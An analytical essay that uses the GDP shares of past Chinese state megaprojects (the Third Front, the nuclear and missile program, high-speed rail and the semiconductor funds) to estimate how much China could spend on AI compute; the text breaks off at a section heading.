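# Chinese State Megaprojects as a Guide to How Much China Could Spend on AI Compute

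## How can past state projects inform an estimate of future AI spending?

A Chinese state megaproject is a program in which the central government commits money, materials and people to one national goal for years. China has run several since 1949, and four have enough records to compare their spending with the size of the economy: the industrialization of the interior under Mao Zedong, the nuclear, missile and satellite program, the high-speed rail network, and the national semiconductor funds. Spending on these projects as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) gives a rough guide to how much China could spend on AI compute if its leaders gave it similar priority.

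AI compute means the chips, servers, data centers and power supply that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. Most of the money goes on chips and servers. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a US estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) put hardware at about 80% of the total cost. Power costs much less. They estimate that 7.4 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than New York City draws on average, might cost about $8 billion. The definition excludes researchers' salaries and the factories that make the chips. Leaving out the factories complicates comparison with the semiconductor funds, which put much of their money into them.

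The Third Front was a secret program that built defense plants and heavy industry in China's interior from 1964 to 1980. Mao and his planners wanted an industrial base that could survive an American or Soviet attack on the coast and the northeast.

China's effort to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite, later officially named Two Bombs, One Satellite, began in the mid-1950s with Soviet help. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its satellite in 1970.

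China's high-speed rail network has grown into the longest in the world since a line between Beijing and Tianjin opened in 2008. The state railway operator and local governments built it, largely with borrowed money.

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, buys stakes in Chinese chip companies. The government raised it in three phases, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, to make the country less dependent on foreign chips.

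### Estimating from four cases

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate a new one. A ministry can estimate what a bridge will cost by studying the drawings or by looking up what the last fifty bridges cost. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the second approach in the 1970s because planners tend to reason from their own plans and leave out whatever they have not thought of.

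Fifty bridges make a distribution, and four programs barely make a range. Suppose, generously, that the four Chinese programs and a future AI program were five independent draws from the same population. Each of the five is then equally likely to be the largest, so the AI program has a one-in-five chance of exceeding all four predecessors and another one-in-five chance of falling below them all. The range from the lowest past share to the highest would miss 40% of the time. (With nineteen past cases it would miss 10% of the time.)

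That supposition is generous. The Third Front and the weapons program overlapped in time and drew on the same defense industries, so they are hardly independent. China also no longer has the planned economy under which it ran them, and people remember these programs partly because they were big. The four cases can show that China has carried a given burden before, which is evidence against the claim that it never could, but they help very little in estimating how likely it is to do so again.

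### What goes into a share of GDP

The same project can easily yield half a dozen different figures for "share of GDP." In an invented example, a country has a GDP of 1,000 billion a year for ten years, and its government spends 100 billion a year on construction. The government announces a 500 billion project, which spends 400 billion over the decade, with 200 billion coming from the state budget and the rest from banks and companies. Annual spending on the project peaks at 80 billion.

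| Amount counted (billions) | Divided by (billions) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 spent over ten years | 1,000 of state construction over ten years | 40% |
| 400 spent over ten years | 10,000 of GDP over ten years | 4% |
| 80 spent in the busiest year | 1,000 of GDP in that year | 8% |
| 500 announced | 10,000 of GDP over ten years | 5% |
| 200 from the state budget | 10,000 of GDP over ten years | 2% |
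| 400 spent over ten years | 1,000 of GDP in a single year | 40% |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the 40% at the top and the 40% at the bottom are unrelated, so a reader who finds "40%" in a history book has to work out which it is. For Mao's China, total fixed investment provides a useful check. It came to about 26% of GDP over 1964–1980, according to official data collected in *Online Appendix to “The Political Development Cycle”* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2023). A program that took 40% of all fixed investment would therefore have taken about 10% of GDP. Capital construction, the planning category for new plants, railways and other works, was only part of fixed investment, so 40% of capital construction would have been less than 10% of GDP.

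Real programs show the same spread. In *Costing Nuclear Programs*, a declassified CIA article from about 1965, Smith used published budgets to analyze the French nuclear program. France authorized 4.5 billion francs for 1963 but spent 3.6 billion, a fifth less. Spending rose from 0.6% of gross national product in 1960 to 1.3% in 1965 (the last year a projection from budget data), averaging roughly 0.9%. Estimates also depend on which costs are counted as part of the program. Appropriations for "The Atom" in the defense budget made up 34% of the money through 1964, but the military part was about two-thirds once Smith had divided up the costs that military and civilian work shared.

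Chinese funds also have registered capital, which is the amount shareholders have committed to pay in over several years. It is firmer than an announced figure, but it doesn't measure actual spending.

For a comparison with AI, the most important choice is whether to count only state money or all investment. In 1965 the state was almost the only investor in Chinese industry, so the two measures are nearly the same. Today each yuan from a state fund may be matched by several from local governments, banks and private firms. Excluding that money makes a modern program look tiny next to the Third Front, but including it credits the state with investment that companies might have made anyway.

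Price changes cause less trouble if spending and GDP are both in the yuan of the same year. Adjusting an old budget only for inflation and then comparing it with today's GDP makes the project look too small, because the economy has also grown enormously in real terms. One percent of GDP was 2.3 billion yuan in 1970 and 1,402 billion in 2025, about 614 times as much. The fairest common measure is therefore actual spending from all sources, in the prices of the time, as a share of GDP in the same years. The peak year should be given separately, though the records do not always allow these calculations.

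### Why Mao-era shares are uncertain

The Third Front and the weapons program were secret, which limits both the data and the methods available for estimating their cost. Smith distinguished a documentary approach, which adds up spending from budgets and other official documents in the country's own currency, from an approach by analogy, which uses the cost of similar facilities elsewhere. The documentary approach works much better for estimating spending as a share of the economy, because spending and national income are in the same currency. For China, however, the CIA could use only analogy. In aerial photographs, a reactor at Baotou looked like the French G-1 reactor at Marcoule, which had cost about $16 million, so the analysts estimated that the Chinese one cost $15–20 million.

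The French uranium-enrichment plant at Pierrelatte gave Smith a way to test how far off such an estimate could be, because he had both a French price and an American equivalent. The French plant was expected to cost 25 to 50% more than the American equivalent, and France was a rich country whose finances were open to inspection. He called the Chinese estimates less precise than those for any other country. He also thought a dollar total was an inadequate measure of the scarce engineers, materials and industrial capacity the program took from China. That seems right, because a budget doesn't show how much a poor country loses when its few hundred best physicists are unavailable for other work.

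Planned prices are a different sort of problem. Mao's planners kept farm prices low and the prices of factory goods high, so that profits gathered in state industry, where the budget could collect them. GDP at those prices gives too much weight to steel and machinery and too little to grain, and a program made of steel and machinery inherits the error. (Low wages push the other way, since they make a program that uses a great deal of labor look cheap.)

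The data in Cheremukhin and colleagues allow a rough test. They derive a price index for each sector by dividing its output at current prices by its index of real output. On their figures, farm prices rose about 22% between 1964 and 1978, while prices in industry and construction fell about 17%. Valuing 1964 output at 1978 prices lowers the share of industry and construction in GDP from 35% to about 28%. Some of that drop reflects factories becoming more productive, and 1978 prices were still set by planners, so 28% is no more accurate than 35%. But a Mao-era share for heavy industry could be off by a fifth because of prices alone.

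The accounts also followed Soviet practice in measuring material product rather than GDP. Material product covers goods and the services that move and sell them, but leaves out schools, hospitals, housing and government. China adopted GDP only in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 1997 its statisticians worked with Hitotsubashi University in Japan to re-estimate the figures back to 1952. In an older official table, the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Gross Domestic Product*, services other than transport, post and trade made up about 16% of GDP in 1964, which gives a rough idea of the gap. A program that took 10% of material product that year would have taken about 8.4% of GDP. The share of GDP would be lower still if the 10% were a share of the usual national-income figure, which also leaves out depreciation.

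### The GDP figures

The tables below give China's GDP at current prices from the latest official series, which the statistics bureau revised after its 2023 economic census. The Mao-era figures are in billions of yuan.

| Year | GDP | Year | GDP | Year | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 91.3 | 1964 | 147.3 | 1973 | 276.1 |
| 1956 | 103.3 | 1965 | 173.7 | 1974 | 283.2 |
| 1957 | 107.4 | 1966 | 189.2 | 1975 | 304.4 |
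| 1958 | 131.5 | 1967 | 179.7 | 1976 | 299.4 |
| 1959 | 145.1 | 1968 | 174.7 | 1977 | 325.5 |
| 1960 | 147.3 | 1969 | 196.6 | 1978 | 368.5 |
| 1961 | 123.5 | 1970 | 228.3 | 1979 | 410.7 |
| 1962 | 116.5 | 1971 | 246.1 | 1980 | 459.6 |
| 1963 | 125.1 | 1972 | 255.7 | | |

The figures for the rail and semiconductor years are in trillions of yuan.

| Year | GDP | Year | GDP | Year | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
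| 2008 | 32.43 | 2014 | 65.58 | 2020 | 103.49 |
| 2009 | 35.45 | 2015 | 70.25 | 2021 | 117.38 |
| 2010 | 41.93 | 2016 | 76.12 | 2022 | 123.40 |
| 2011 | 49.57 | 2017 | 84.74 | 2023 | 129.43 |
| 2012 | 54.75 | 2018 | 93.60 | 2024 | 134.81 |
| 2013 | 60.37 | 2019 | 100.59 | 2025 | 140.19 |

Total GDP for the Third Front years, 1964–1980, varies little between editions of the data. It is 4.52 trillion yuan in the current series, 4.45 trillion in the older official table and 4.47 trillion in the edition that Cheremukhin and colleagues used. This agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because all three editions rest on the same planned prices.

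GDP figures for recent years have been revised more. GDP for 2008 was 30.07 trillion yuan in one official compilation and 31.40 trillion in a later yearbook, and is now put at 32.43 trillion, so a share of GDP calculated from the oldest figure is 8% too high. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2024) raised GDP for 2023 by 2.7%, partly because of census results and partly because it had changed how it values urban residents' housing services. Routine revisions are much smaller. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Announcement of the National Bureau of Statistics on the Final Verification* (2025) lowered GDP for 2024 by less than 0.1%. The 2025 figure, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), is still preliminary, and a final one is due by January 2027.

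One percent of China's 2025 GDP is about 1.4 trillion yuan, or about $207 billion at the June 2026 market rate of about 6.77 yuan to the dollar. The yuan traded between 6.7727 and 6.7784 on June 10, according to etnet's *【聚焦人幣】人民幣兌一美元即期收跌72點子，報6.7774* (2026), a Hong Kong market report. The official reference rate of 6.8109 on June 30, from Xinhua's *Market exchange rates in China* (2026), gives $206 billion, and the 2025 average rate of 7.1429 gives $196 billion. Exchange rates matter for chips that China buys abroad, but the share of GDP in yuan is a better guide for concrete, power lines and domestic chips.

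### The American version of the estimate

Berg and Ho have applied this reasoning to the United States. To explore what would happen if the US government started an "AI Manhattan Project", they based its budget on two precedents. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP, a share equal to about $122 billion today. At the height of the Apollo program, NASA received 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

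From there the calculation is short. They assume $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% of it going on hardware. Each dollar buys what it buys in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar, and that figure improves by 30% a year. All the chips then train one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their theoretical speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the speed:

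0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

A separate projection from Nvidia's sales gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho's final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

These results depend heavily on measurement choices. Berg and Ho take a peak-year share and hold it for three years, and the Apollo figure is NASA's whole budget. Using the Manhattan Project's 0.4% instead would halve the first result. The sales projection also somewhat weakens the case for a national project, since it implies that American buyers were on course to spend about that much without one. Much of the gain comes from pooling. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI hardware under one organization would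 multiply the largest project's compute by four to five. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, describes a similar change in China, which holds about 12% of the world's AI compute throughout but moves it towards a single national effort. A share of GDP doesn't capture this gain, because pooling need not require extra spending.

The same 0.4 to 0.8% of China's GDP would be 0.56 to 1.1 trillion yuan a year, or roughly $83 to $166 billion. The American formula for converting money into computation doesn't work for China, because it assumes that a buyer can get as many leading chips as it can pay for, at something like today's price. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan or a surge in demand could make this assumption false even for the United States. China faces export controls, which are restrictions by the United States and its allies on selling it advanced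 chips and chipmaking tools, so a yuan spent on AI compute there may buy much less than the formula implies.

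## What did the Third Front cost, and what did it produce?

The Great Leap Forward, Mao's crash industrialization of 1958–1962, ended in a famine that killed about 30 million people. In early 1964, the draft of China's next five-year plan put food, clothing and everyday goods ahead of heavy industry. Mao disliked the draft, and in May he told Deng Xiaoping and other leaders that China needed a military rear. He divided the country into three fronts: the coast, the provinces behind it, and a Third Front in the mountainous west and center, where the new industrial base would be built.

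Mao's colleagues, who feared another Great Leap Forward, offered him surveys and a few projects. According to Meyskens's *The Third Front Campaign*, they backed the full program only in August, after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, a reported clash between North Vietnamese boats and American warships. The United States bombed North Vietnam, and on 7 August Congress authorized President Johnson to use force there. At meetings on 17 and 20 August, Mao demanded that factories split in two and send one half inland, and that railway builders short of rails take them from other lines. The leadership made the Third Front its first priority.

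Historians disagree about how much the incident changed. Naughton, in *The Third Front* (1988), described broad support for the program among national leaders, while Meyskens, in *Mao's Third Front* (2020), argues that Mao used the foreign threat to overcome their resistance. Marukawa (1993), in *中国の「三線建設」（I）*, a Japanese study of how the program developed, argues that Mao would have rejected the draft plan with or without a threat, because he wanted a new investment drive and wanted to regain the control of economic policy he had lost after the Great Leap. Mao's instructions to planners by June 1965 support this reading, since he was telling them to spend less and take longer even as the American force in Vietnam grew fast. But he had pressed for the program since May 1964 without getting it, and whatever his motives, the other leaders agreed only because of the war in Vietnam.

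### Central control and its limits

To avoid repeating the chaos of the Great Leap, the leaders gave central planners sole authority over the Third Front and barred local officials from starting their own projects. In January 1965 Mao bypassed the State Planning Commission by setting up a "small planning committee" under Yu Qiuli, the oil minister. A regional committee in Chengdu could approve sites and schedules in the southwest. Each large project had a headquarters that brought together the ministry, the builders, the army and the construction bank. New supply bureaus delivered materials to the sites.

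Marukawa found that these formal controls did little to hold spending down. The ministries had already chosen many sites hastily and independently, and some used the call for a Third Front to revive large projects that the government had shelved after the Great Leap. In mid-1965 planners proposed 108 billion yuan of capital construction nationwide for 1966–1970, with 40–50 billion of it for the Third Front. Mao thought this was too much, so they cut the plan to 85 billion, including 36 billion for the Third Front. In the first year, actual spending was 18.8 billion against a budget of 15.6 billion, or 20.9 billion including money from outside the budget. Spending in the Third Front provinces alone was 10.6 billion in 1966, including ordinary projects there, which equaled 29% of the program's allotment for all five years.

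The first wave of construction was in the southwest, facing the American threat in Vietnam. It included railways between the capitals of Sichuan, Guizhou and Yunnan, a steel city at Panzhihua, coal mines at Liupanshui, and a weapons complex in the mountains around Chongqing. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the party, interrupted construction in late 1966. Red Guards seized Peng Dehuai, a deputy head of the Chengdu committee, and the committee collapsed. Work continued where possible, probably because the ministries' chains of command had survived.

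After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, the leadership ordered a second wave of hundreds of projects, shifting the emphasis to the northwest and central China. President Nixon's visit in 1972 eased the fear of war, and planners started almost nothing new after that. Meyskens notes that about a third of the national construction budget still went to finishing existing projects until the late 1970s. Some 15 million people worked on the Third Front, about a million of them from the cities.

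### From 205 billion yuan to a share of GDP

The standard total appears in Yang (2016), in *文革期間的國民經濟*, a history of the economy during the Cultural Revolution by a former reporter for the state news agency. He puts capital construction in the Third Front region at 205.268 billion yuan for 1965–1980, or 39.01% of the national total. His count starts in 1965 because most building did. With the official GDP series, three steps turn it into a share of GDP:

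1. National capital construction was 205.3 ÷ 0.3901 = 526 billion yuan.
2. GDP over 1965–1980 was 4,371 billion yuan, so capital construction took 526 ÷ 4,371 = 12.0% of it.
3. The Third Front took 39.01% of that 12.0%, which is 4.7% of GDP.

Adding 1964 to the GDP total lowers the result to 4.5%. The Third Front's share of all fixed investment was roughly 18%, not 40%.

The choice of end date changes total spending much more than its share of GDP. Marukawa gives 127 billion yuan for 1965–1975, which was 43.5% of capital construction and 5.1% of GDP. If the 205 billion yuan count covers the same provinces, it includes another 78 billion from 1976–1980, or 4.2% of GDP, after the campaign had ended. The full 205 billion is therefore too high if the Third Front is dated from 1964 to 1971, as Naughton dated it in 1988.

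Spending was very uneven. The table shows the share of capital construction that went to the eleven Third Front provinces, excluding money that official statistics did not assign to any province.

| Year | Share | Year | Share | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 32.6% | 1967 | 53.6% | 1971 | 54.6% |
| 1964 | 34.5% | 1968 | 47.4% | 1972 | 49.2% |
| 1965 | 46.5% | 1969 | 53.7% | 1973 | 43.1% |
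| 1966 | 54.0% | 1970 | 56.6% | 1974 | 39.1% |

The jump from 34.5% to 54.0% took two years. Capital construction in the eleven provinces was 4.5% of GDP in 1965 and 5.6% in 1966. A rough estimate for the peak in 1970 is 6 to 7%, and probably nearer 7%. About a tenth of all capital construction was not assigned to any province, and the Third Front took about 56.6% of the rest, or 51% of the total. If total capital construction was at its average of 12% of GDP, the Third Front's part was 6.1% of GDP. But 1970 was a boom year, and the plan called for capital construction to rise by 46% over 1969. GDP grew by 16%, so if capital construction was about 11% of GDP in 1969, as it was in 1966, the planned rise would have brought it to nearly 14%, and the Third Front's part to about 7%.

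Meyskens's book puts the cost at 20.5 billion yuan, exactly a tenth of Yang's figure. This must be a decimal error, which is easy to make because Chinese statistics count in units of 100 million. Meyskens rightly calls the program the most expensive industrial campaign of the Mao era, which it could hardly have been at 20.5 billion yuan, or about 0.5% of GDP. The eleven provinces spent half that amount in 1966 alone.

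### What the total includes

The total covers every capital construction project in the region, including those unrelated to the Third Front. In four of the eleven provinces, only the western part belonged to the Third Front. Marukawa still thinks the true cost was close to the total. Military industry and research received about 20.8 billion of the 127 billion yuan spent in 1965–1975, or 16%, while transport, energy and basic materials each received at least as much. (Meyskens says about a quarter of the funding went to factories for war materiel, which fits if he means a quarter of the industrial investment.) Spending was spread this widely because planners were trying to reproduce the entire chain from ore to finished aircraft in places that often had no railway.

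The total leaves out other costs. The coastal provinces built their own "small Third Fronts" in nearby mountains, and the government ordered civilian factories to produce weapons regardless of cost. Yang considers the expense of those orders impossible to count. Low wages also kept the total down. A rural recruit earned about 32 yuan a month and often kept about six, after his village had taken the rest for food, lodging and its own funds. Like the weapons program, the Third Front also used up scarce skills, which don't appear in any budget. According to Naughton, in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* (2024), the best workers at the country's only real car factory, in Changchun, competed to go to the new plant in the mountains.

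It is harder to estimate what the state would have spent in these provinces without the campaign. Batson (2020), in *China's security fears and the Cold War economy*, a review of Meyskens's book, notes that they received 30% or less of national investment before and after it. If they would have received 30% anyway, the campaign raised their share of capital construction by nine percentage points, worth about 1.1% of GDP on average and perhaps 3% at the peak. This understates the burden, because Third Front money also replaced ordinary investment inside these provinces, and without the campaign the state might have invested less and let people consume more. The average annual wage in state enterprises and offices fell from 661 yuan in 1964 to 605 in 1976. Still, the 4.7% of GDP that the state spent in the region includes a good deal of spending that the campaign redirected rather than added.

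### What the money built

Yang credits the program with 8,046 kilometers of new railway and the new industrial cities of Panzhihua (steel), Liupanshui (coal), Jinchang (nickel) and Shiyan (trucks). Panzhihua's steelworks is still running. Marukawa counts more than 2,000 large and medium-sized enterprises and research institutes, including backup plants for the nuclear program. About 380 of the projects were relocations, which by early 1971 had moved some 140,000 employees and 38,000 machines inland.

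Construction itself was wasteful. By 1980 the 205 billion yuan had produced 114.5 billion yuan of working fixed assets, so each yuan of assets had taken 1.79 yuan of investment. The rest of the country, on the same figures, needed 1.42 yuan. At that rate, the Third Front would have produced another 30 billion yuan of plant and railway. The worst years were 1966–1970, when only 46.7% of the region's investment became usable assets within the period. Even during the Great Leap, the national figure was 62.2%.

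That calculation treats every finished plant as a success, but many made next to nothing. Planners wanted sites close to mountains, dispersed and hidden, in caves if necessary. One bearing factory was built 80 kilometers from the nearest city, where the water was contaminated, and trucks had to bring in drinking water for years. The steelworks at Jiuquan, in the northwest, produced 620,000 tons of pig iron in 1985 but only 5,900 tons of steel. Shuicheng, in Guizhou, produced 500,000 tons of iron and 35,000 tons of steel. Naughton writes that many plants produced nothing at all and that many others made tiny batches of goods that workers more or less assembled by hand.

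The Second Auto Works is his extreme case. Its planners scattered the plant through several valleys around Shiyan, in Hubei, where it made very few trucks. The whole enterprise eventually moved to Wuhan, a major city, where it did well and formed joint ventures with Peugeot and other foreign carmakers. Some firms from the electronics base in Guizhou opened offices in Shenzhen as soon as the government created the special economic zone there, and later moved substantial operations to it. The 20,000 army engineers who moved to Shenzhen between 1979 and 1982 had similar skills. These later successes should not be counted as returns on the Third Front, because the reformers were mostly recovering people and machines that had been among China's best before they went into the mountains.

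The railway from Chengdu to Kunming is the hardest achievement to judge. It runs about 1,100 kilometers through some of the roughest country in China, and 2,100 workers died building it. Engineers had to rebuild many stretches to correct design errors, and the line rarely carried passengers in the 1980s and 1990s. When China built a modern line between the two cities, it abandoned about a quarter of the old route and bypassed Panzhihua, one of the main reasons for building the original. Naughton is unsure how much the Third Front contributed to today's connection.

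An official review in 1984 assessed which projects had succeeded, but sources differ on what its best-known figure, 48%, means. Batson reports that 48% of projects were successful. Meyskens writes that 48% were worth developing further and that the other 52% "were abandoned". "Abandoned" is probably too strong, because Yang describes plants that merged, switched to other products or moved to cities, as well as plants that closed. Either way, by the government's own account, about half the projects were not worth continuing as they stood. Naughton first came across the term "Third Front" in 1982, in an article by a Chinese economist who lamented that "we wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front", which is also about half of what was spent.

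Naughton concluded in 1988 that the Third Front's damage to China's development was "certainly more far-reaching than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution". He was counting the growth China missed because its scarcest capital was in the wrong place for decades, which investment totals leave out. Factories stopped by a year of street fighting can start up again, while a steelworks built in the wrong valley remains a problem for as long as it operates.

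### Local gains and a national loss

The places that received the plants may still have gained. A simple comparison of towns with and without factories can't test this, because governments usually put factories where industry would have grown anyway. *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou 2017), presented at the American Economic Association's 2018 meeting, gets around this problem by using the planners' unusual preference for rugged terrain near a railway. When placing the Second Auto Works, they gave up a site in Hunan partly because its valleys were not steep enough.

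Fan and Zou compared 73 prefectures (the administrative units between province and county) in the Third Front region, excluding provincial capitals and the more urban prefectures. They measured the share of local jobs in large and medium-sized plants in 1985, which averaged 1.1%, and the share in private manufacturing in 2004, which averaged 2.7%. They controlled for slope, distance to the 1962 railway network and a range of earlier conditions. Once they had accounted for terrain and railways, a prefecture's level of urbanization in 1964 no longer helped much to predict how much investment it received. It still did outside the region, so the method would not have worked there.

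Places where Third Front employment was one percentage point higher in 1985 had private manufacturing employment 1.6 points higher in 2004. The preferred estimate is 2.1 points, about 80% of the average. It uses the timing of the railways, on the grounds that planners in a hurry passed over places whose line came slightly too late. The same increase in Third Front employment raised the productivity of private firms by about 10% and manufacturing wages by about 3%. The employment effect also appears among private firms founded between 1985 and 1998, before the main wave of privatization, so it does not come from state plants changing hands. For those firms it was 0.5 points, or 58% of the group's average. The additional factory workers were local people leaving farming, so migration does not explain the effect either.

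These effects are large for subsidies that had dwindled by the late 1970s, but they are measured per surviving job. A plant that cost millions and closed before 1985 isn't counted, so we can't use the results to estimate the return per yuan of Third Front spending.

They also don't show what the country as a whole gained, because every prefecture in the comparison is in the interior. For example, a hypothetical plant might make goods worth 100 on the coast but only 70 in the mountains, and bring its neighbors another 10 in skills, suppliers and customers in either place. Putting it in the mountains makes the mountain prefecture better off by 80, but the coastal city that would otherwise have had it is worse off by 110, so the country loses 30. A comparison among mountain prefectures would correctly measure the neighbors' gain of 10 but not the country's loss of 30.

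The program could still have produced a net gain if the benefit to neighbors were much larger in poor places, as it would be if one big push could lift a region out of a poverty trap. Fan and Zou tested for this and found that firms in the Third Front region were much less productive than firms elsewhere, and that the benefit to neighbors was about the same in less and more developed prefectures. The published version, *Industrialization from scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2021), keeps the conclusion that the Third Front reduced regional inequality but probably made the economy as a whole less efficient.

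The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first, because the prefectures in the sample were all poor and rural to begin with. A benefit that stays constant across them might be different in Shanghai. If the benefit were larger there, the national loss would be greater than the conclusion implies. The benefit would have to be much smaller there to reverse the result.

### The case for it as defense

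Mao built the Third Front to prepare for war, not to raise output. Its defenders say that China faced two hostile nuclear powers, had no strong ally, and had most of its industry in fourteen large cities within reach of bombers. A country in that position might sensibly pay for protection against an attack, even if the attack never came. The program may also have signaled that China could fight a long war. Meyskens grants that it was perhaps excessive, but he compares it with what the other powers were doing, which included making enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world many times over.

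Official histories now defend the program differently, as an early effort to develop the poor interior. Batson rejects this and argues that fear drove the program. According to Naughton, the many Chinese books and documentaries about the program celebrate the builders' sacrifices and never discuss whether it was worth the cost.

He answers the strategic argument by saying that small, half-finished machinery plants in remote valleys might not have survived a nuclear attack, and would have done little for a country whose large cities had just been destroyed. He calls their role "purely symbolic" and says they never brought any concrete military benefit. The last point doesn't settle much, because the plants were meant for an attack that never came. His point about half-finished plants is stronger. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on the border in 1969, during China's most dangerous years. The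 program had by then been under construction for four years, but more than half of what it spent in the second half of the decade had yet to become a usable plant or railway.

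## What did the nuclear, missile and satellite program cost, and what explains its results?

Mao wanted nuclear weapons to prevent an attack, and the program to build them cost less and worked better than the Third Front, which he built to survive one. The United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and again in 1954, when Beijing was fighting the Nationalist government on Taiwan. On 15 January 1955 the party leadership decided to build an atomic bomb, according to *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025), a history by two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geologists had found uranium in Guangxi three months earlier.

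The Soviet Union was reluctant to help China develop nuclear weapons. In 1949 Stalin refused to let a Chinese delegation see Soviet nuclear facilities and showed it a film about nuclear tests instead, according to Shen Zhihua (2003), who draws on Russian archives. In 1954 Khrushchev told the Chinese that a bomb of their own would be a waste, because Soviet weapons protected the whole socialist camp. A year later he agreed to help with civilian nuclear research. The Soviets supplied a reactor and a cyclotron and trained Chinese scientists, and China sold them its surplus uranium in return, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Wilson Center notes that Mao intended from the outset to use this civilian help as the foundation for weapons.

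The Soviet Union agreed in October 1957 to help China with missiles and to supply a sample atomic bomb, after Mao had backed Khrushchev against rivals who tried to remove him. It sent China nearly a thousand nuclear specialists in all. But in 1958 the two governments quarreled over Soviet plans for a joint fleet and a naval radio station in China, and over China's shelling of a Nationalist-held island. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet government wrote that it was postponing delivery of the sample bomb and the technical data to avoid disturbing its test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. It recalled its experts in July 1960, and the last of the military ones left by the end of August. The Chinese named their bomb Project 596 after the year and month of the 1959 letter (The Star, *How China used a ‘paper tiger’ to emerge as a nuclear weapon superpower*, 2024).

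| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| November 1960 | Launch of a short-range missile copied from a foreign design |
| June 1964 | Launch of a longer-range missile of Chinese design |
| October 1964 | Test of a fission bomb (22 kilotons) |
| October 1966 | Test of a missile carrying a nuclear warhead |
| June 1967 | Test of a hydrogen bomb (3.3 megatons) |
| April 1970 | Launch of a satellite |

In 1958 Mao allowed ten years for the bomb. In May 1961 the nuclear ministry proposed to test one in 1964, and it met that date. China tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, a step that took France eight years. The satellite took longer. Mao announced in 1958 that China would have one, but little happened until the end of 1964, when the physicist Zhao Jiuzhang wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai, arguing that work on a satellite and work on an intercontinental missile would benefit each other.

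### What the bomb estimates count

Most published cost estimates cover only nuclear work up to the October 1964 test, so they leave out the missiles, the satellite and most of the work on the hydrogen bomb.

The most detailed public estimate from the time is in *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?* (Barnett, 1966), an essay by an army engineer studying at the US Army War College. Barnett listed the facilities a bomb program needs and priced their construction and operation at American costs. He estimated a total of $2.5 billion for 1957–1964, with the annual cost at $470 million by the end of that period. He had no figures for some items, such as the bomb's electronics, so he set his operating costs high to compensate.

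One of Barnett's items probably never existed. He doubted that the gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou could have enriched enough uranium in time, so he assumed that China had finished the enrichment electromagnetically, with small machines scattered through universities and factories. Nobody had reported such an effort on any large scale, and later histories credit the Lanzhou plant alone.

Smith, the CIA analyst, also based his estimate on the cost of Western facilities, but his total was only about $1 billion through 1964. He put investment at $500–600 million or more, including equipment and technical help that the Soviet Union had given for free, and then estimated total spending from the usual ratio of investment to total spending in Western programs. The two estimates differ partly because Smith priced plants that the CIA had found, mostly from the air, while Barnett priced everything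 he thought a program must have. Smith's figure is more likely to be too low, and Barnett's is more likely to be too high.

Barnett also collected the cost estimates then in circulation. The most common was about $250 million, which a writer in the *Far East Economic Review* calculated was equal to five days of Chinese government spending. A Taiwanese researcher estimated at least $1.5 billion. *U.S. News & World Report* estimated $400 million a year, which Barnett took to mean somewhat less than $2.8 billion in total, and *Nation's Business* guessed $2.5 billion for 1959–1964.

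*Newsweek* had put the cost of France's first bomb at $200 million, but Smith, who had the French budgets, found that France had spent about $1.1 billion before its first test. Since journalists underestimated France's spending by a factor of about five, there is no reason to trust the low estimate of $250 million for China.

The political scientist Morton Halperin wrote that the weapons program had probably cost China about 2% of its gross national product (GNP). Barnett pointed out that this could mean 2% of a single year's GNP or 2% of every year's GNP over the program. Halperin put GNP at $35–45 billion for 1957, so the first reading gives $700–900 million. GNP from 1957 to 1964 added up to about $340 billion, so the second gives $6.8 billion, at least seven times as much.

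*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, puts the cost of China's nuclear program at 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices. Writers usually trace this number to *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, but the article cites *The Nuclear Express* (2009), by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, and doesn't say which years the figure covers. Its origin and dates are therefore unconfirmed. Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes a figure of $4.1 billion to unnamed Western experts. This is probably the same estimate, because 10.7 billion yuan converts to $4.1 billion at 2.6 yuan to the dollar, close to the exchange rate of the time.

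The other yuan figure, 2.8 billion, is much lower. Chan (2014), *The day China entered nuclear age*, quotes it from a magazine published by a state-owned missile company. It is unclear from the quotation which years or parts of the program the figure covers. A military specialist in the same article says nobody knows the exact cost because so much of the record is still secret.

### The bomb as a share of GDP

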